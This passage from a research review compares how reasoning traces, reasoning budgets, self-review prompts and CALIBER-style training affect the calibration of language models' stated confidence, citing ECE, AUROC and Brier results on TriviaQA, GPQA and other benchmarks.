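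With each step (apparently a tenth of the trace), the student's ECE over the whole TriviaQA sample fell by 0.007 and its AUROC rose by 0.008, while its accuracy rose by only 0.003. The other reasoning models also improved steadily on most measures. The instruct models generally showed no steady trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning. Instruct models write shorter traces, so each tenth adds less new text.

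### Which parts of the trace matter

To find out what drives the improvement, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to edit the student's traces in two ways, then prompted the student for its confidence again. One version removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". The other removed every detour, such as alternatives and retracted steps, and left only a straight path to the answer. Each cell gives ECE, the upper limit on average confidence (accuracy plus ECE), and AUROC.

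| Trace | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace with forced confidence assessment | 0.042, 76.9%, 0.782 | 0.195, 68.6%, 0.749 |
| Without the assessment | 0.063, 78.5%, 0.763 | 0.187, 68.1%, 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109, 83.5%, 0.837 | 0.262, 76.2%, 0.784 |
| Without detours | 0.161, 89.2%, 0.734 | 0.341, 84.1%, 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150, 84.7%, 0.689 | 0.359, 81.6%, 0.618 |

Removing the detours raised ECE the most. The student was about as accurate as before, but much more confident. On TriviaQA, its ECE was slightly higher than with no trace.

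Yoon and colleagues conclude that removing the detours also makes the student worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this depends on the baseline. The edited traces appear to lack the forced assessment as well, so the fair comparison is with the second row. On that comparison, removing the detours lowered AUROC by 0.03 on TriviaQA and raised it by 0.01 on NonambigQA. Detours therefore seem mainly to lower the student's confidence. Most of the improvement in AUROC comes from having a relevant trace at all, since even one without detours raised it from 0.618 to 0.728 on NonambigQA.

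Without hedges, the student was more overconfident but ranked its answers better. On TriviaQA it almost always stated 65% or 95% confidence, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that using only two levels raised its AUROC. But merging levels can raise AUROC only if the distinctions within the merged levels were worse than chance. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1, which probably knew many of the answers, wrote more assertively on questions the student got right.

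The pruned traces are also shorter, so this experiment changes length and content together. In a separate test that changed mainly the length, Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished traces to make reasoning models continue, and found no reliable improvement in the Brier score on NonambigQA. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

### Giving instruct models the same kind of trace

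The most direct way to separate the effects of training and reasoning style is to change how a model reasons without changing its weights. Yoon and colleagues did this by putting three of the student's TriviaQA traces in the prompts of three instruct models as examples to imitate. Each table cell gives the value without the examples, then with them.

| Instruct model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
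|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.135, 0.091 | 0.714, 0.784 | 0.309, 0.269 | 0.658, 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.150, 0.029 | 0.631, 0.796 | 0.338, 0.126 | 0.573, 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.118, 0.096 | 0.712, 0.798 | 0.326, 0.279 | 0.670, 0.759 |

Every value improved with the examples, but the figures without them come from a two-turn prompt that worked less well for some of these models than the single-turn prompt in the main benchmark. Compared with the single-turn results, ECE with the examples was still better in every case, but Qwen's AUROC on NonambigQA was slightly lower (0.696 against 0.720).

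For Qwen, the examples closed 44% of the single-turn ECE gap between the instruct model and the DeepSeek student on TriviaQA, and 27% on NonambigQA. The rest of the gap could come from the student's training or from imperfect imitation. Without reasoning training, GLM-4 matched its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1, on TriviaQA (both 0.029) and beat it on NonambigQA (0.126 against 0.209).

Users can switch Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on and off, which allows another comparison with fixed weights. When the model chose among named confidence levels without probability ranges, thinking lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose by about 0.11 on both. As with the DeepSeek student, the improvement in ECE on NonambigQA depended on the format, and it disappeared when Qwen3 wrote a probability directly.

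### Fixed reasoning budgets on the same questions

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model might have direct access to an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, or it might have to write out alternative answers first and then summarise the results of that search.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered each of 270 questions under several reasoning budgets, from zero to about 3,500 tokens. The set had 99 questions from GSM8K, 66 from TriviaQA, 40 from SimpleQA, 39 from MMLU with the answer options removed, and 26 from AIME 2024. Traces that reached the budget were cut off, and those that ended early were extended by adding "Wait," and having the model continue.

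They compared the student's stated confidence with semantic entropy, a relative of agreement. It takes ten answers sampled without any trace, groups those with the same meaning and computes

$$H=-\sum_k s_k\log s_k$$

where s_k is the share of answers in group k. Low entropy means that the answers mostly agree. Ten immediate answers use about as many tokens as one 200-token trace, so the two methods cost roughly the same. Each cell gives accuracy and AUROC.

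| Questions | Stated confidence, no trace | Stated confidence, 200-token trace | Semantic entropy, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 39%, 0.56 | 55%, 0.72 | 37%, 0.88 |
| 126 on facts | 51%, 0.66 | 53%, 0.84 | 47%, 0.89 |
| 134 on mathematics | 27%, 0.59 | 56%, 0.73 | 25%, 0.86 |

The factual questions give the clearest evidence that the trace helps. Accuracy rose by only 2 points, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, a larger change than chance is likely to produce with 126 questions. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the trace doubled accuracy. The remaining mistakes were on a different, harder set of questions, which may be easier to recognise as hard.

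With budgets of up to 500 tokens, accuracy over all questions reached 63% and AUROC reached 0.80. The student stated about 95% confidence when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Podolak and Verma don't report ECE, but these figures imply an average confidence of about 89%, so ECE would be at least 0.26. The trace made the student's confidence fairly good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but didn't make it accurate.

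Podolak and Verma conclude that the student has no hidden information about its own uncertainty and must generate it by reasoning. Their semantic entropy results count against the strong form of this claim. Semantic entropy across ten answers written without a trace predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.88. The student's output distribution thus contained a good deal of information about which questions it would get wrong, but the single confidence number it stated did not reflect this. Answering without a trace also differs from what the student was trained to do.

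In a further test, GPT-4o-mini read the student's longest traces, listed the answers considered in them and predicted which one the student would give. The entropy of this prediction identified wrong answers about as well as the student's own confidence did (AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851), so the traces contain enough information to produce confidence scores of that quality. But the correlation between the two scores had a magnitude of only 0.57, so the student's confidence does not simply reflect what another model finds in the trace.

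On factual questions, AUROC kept rising as Podolak and Verma extended the traces, whereas Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding "Wait," to theirs. Yoon and colleagues extended traces that were already complete, while many of Podolak and Verma's shorter budgets stopped the student before it would normally have finished. Podolak and Verma also prompted the student to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned.

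### Higher reasoning effort

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on questions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU, StrategyQA (which requires unstated intermediate steps), GPQA and SimpleQA. They don't describe any of the four models as distilled, and DeepSeek-R1 is the students' teacher.

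The models usually stated more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five tests was −1. A model that states the same high confidence on every test would have the same correlation, because its ECE would be that confidence minus its accuracy. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, so its confidence adapted somewhat better to each test's difficulty.

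Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only for Claude and o3-mini, at low, medium and high effort. Averaged over all the tests, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, which is in tension with their main claim. The effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning produced more right answers.

- On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points and nearly all of the error is overconfidence, stated confidence rose by about 5 points, half as much as accuracy.
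- On StrategyQA, which the models already found fairly easy, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

The stronger evidence for Mei and colleagues' claim comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning reinforces the original mistake.

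This is consistent with the benefit of a trace on factual questions. The studies of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B mostly compare little or no reasoning with an ordinary trace, while Claude and o3-mini reason for a while even at low effort. A model may learn something about its uncertainty by considering a few alternatives, then gain nothing from doing so again. Similarly, a larger reasoning budget made s1.1 more accurate but no better at abstaining on unanswerable questions.

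The measures also differ. More confidence on wrong answers raises ECE, but AUROC can still improve if confidence on right answers rises by more. Mei and colleagues report ECE and the largest gap in any confidence bin, but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether deeper reasoning makes confidence less useful for choosing which answers to check.

### A second look at a finished trace

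Mei and colleagues also separated solving a question from judging the solution. After a model answered, it read its own trace in a new session and stated a new confidence without changing the answer. They tried three prompts: the first asked neutrally for a confidence, the second asked the model to identify flaws first, and the third also asked for flaws first but hid the original confidence.

When asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra, the model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct answer is 1969. When asked to find flaws, it noted that the trace relied on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%. On a chemistry question that o3-mini got wrong with 95% confidence, confidence stayed at 95% with the neutral prompt but fell to 75% and 80% with the two critical prompts.

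On the three harder tests, the neutral prompt slightly raised average ECE and the critical prompts lowered it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved, particularly on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

Asking a model to find flaws may simply lower its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. That would reduce ECE on SimpleQA, where all four models answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. It would raise ECE on easier questions, and the prompt that hid the original confidence did raise it slightly on StrategyQA. The wording of the second prompt seems to matter more than the second look. The two-turn prompt of Zeng and colleagues, which didn't ask for flaws, had made DeepSeek-R1 much more overconfident on SimpleQA.

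### Why long traces look worse

Zeng and colleagues grouped answers to GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA by trace length. Longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Up to about 10,000 tokens, ECE showed no clear trend, so confidence must have fallen by roughly as much as accuracy. Beyond that length, ECE rose modestly for the smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 rarely wrote such long traces, and its ECE stayed low when it did.

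Models write longer traces on harder questions, so these results don't show that long reasoning harms accuracy or calibration. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy questions with traces of 3,000 tokens and 40% of hard ones with traces of 12,000. Its stated confidence depends only on difficulty, at 90% for easy questions and 70% for hard ones. Its short traces are then perfectly calibrated and its long traces overconfident by 30 points. Even if a higher token limit raised accuracy on the hard questions from 40% to 50%, the long traces would still be less accurate and less well calibrated than the short ones.

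To measure the effect of length, a researcher has to compare different amounts of reasoning on the same question. Yoon and colleagues cut one trace at several points, while Podolak and Verma run every question at every reasoning budget. Both designs hold difficulty fixed, but cutting a trace or adding "Wait," produces text that the model wouldn't have written by itself. Mei and colleagues avoid most of that problem by using effort settings, but researchers don't know exactly what a setting changes inside a commercial model.

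Sampling many traces for one question and comparing the long ones with the short ones gives only limited evidence about the effect of length. A trace may be long because an early mistake led to a contradiction and the model had to start again, in which case the length would be a result of the model's difficulty, not its cause.

The correlation can still be useful to users. If a student's long traces are wrong more often and its stated confidence doesn't fall enough to match, trace length is a second warning sign that takes no extra work to measure.

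### Confidence before and after reasoning

A confidence stated before reasoning answers a different question from one stated afterwards. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define the two as

$$p_{\text{before}}=P(\text{correct}\mid x),\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(\text{correct}\mid x,r,a)$$

where x is the question, r the trace and a the answer. The first is the model's chance of solving the question with a trace it has yet to write. The second is the chance that the answer it has just given is right.

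Both differ from the zero-budget confidence in the experiments above. There the student judged an answer it had to give immediately, whereas p_before forecasts the result of reasoning it has yet to do. A student could rightly state 10% for its immediate answer to an AIME problem and 60% for its chance of solving it with a full trace.

For a calibrated model, p_after must equal p_before when averaged over the traces the model might write. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. Half of its traces are sound and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half are muddled and do so 30% of the time. A calibrated model would state 60% before reasoning, then 90% after a sound trace and 30% after a muddled one, which average 60%. Confidence should therefore rise after some traces and fall after others. It may rise slightly after most traces, as long as larger falls after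 the rest balance the rises. If a model's confidence is higher on average after reasoning than before, at least one of the two probabilities is miscalibrated.

Reasoning improves confidence by spreading these values apart. For perfectly calibrated probabilities, the expected Brier score on a question falls by exactly the variance of p_after:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_{\text{before}}-y)^2\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[(p_{\text{after}}-y)^2\right]=\text{Var}(p_{\text{after}}\mid x)$$

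Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the score falls from 0.24 to 0.15. If every trace led the model to the same confidence, the variance would be zero and the trace would not make its confidence more accurate, however long it was.

CALIBER trains a model with reinforcement learning to state both p_before and p_after in one response. The reward for p_before is highest when it matches the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeeded, and the reward for p_after is highest when it matches the outcome of the individual attempt, 1 or 0. Finlay and colleagues regard any other pairing as a mismatch. Rewarding p_after against the success rate is the more serious mismatch, because it teaches the model to ignore what the trace revealed. Rewarding p_before against single outcomes adds noise but still favours the success rate on average.

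CALIBER was used to train models with 7 and 30 billion parameters for 500 steps. On the mathematics test BigMathDigits, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method that states confidence only once. This model also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The 30-billion-parameter model also had the best ECE on BigMathDigits. Outside mathematics, the subject it was trained on, CALIBER had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, but not on SimpleQA. Matching each confidence to its own target helped most on questions unlike those in training.

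Finlay and colleagues don't describe either model as distilled, so these results show what training can achieve rather than how the DeepSeek students behave. The earlier comparisons measured those students' stated confidence only as p_after. A student could judge its own answers poorly and still predict accurately which questions it is likely to solve, or the reverse.
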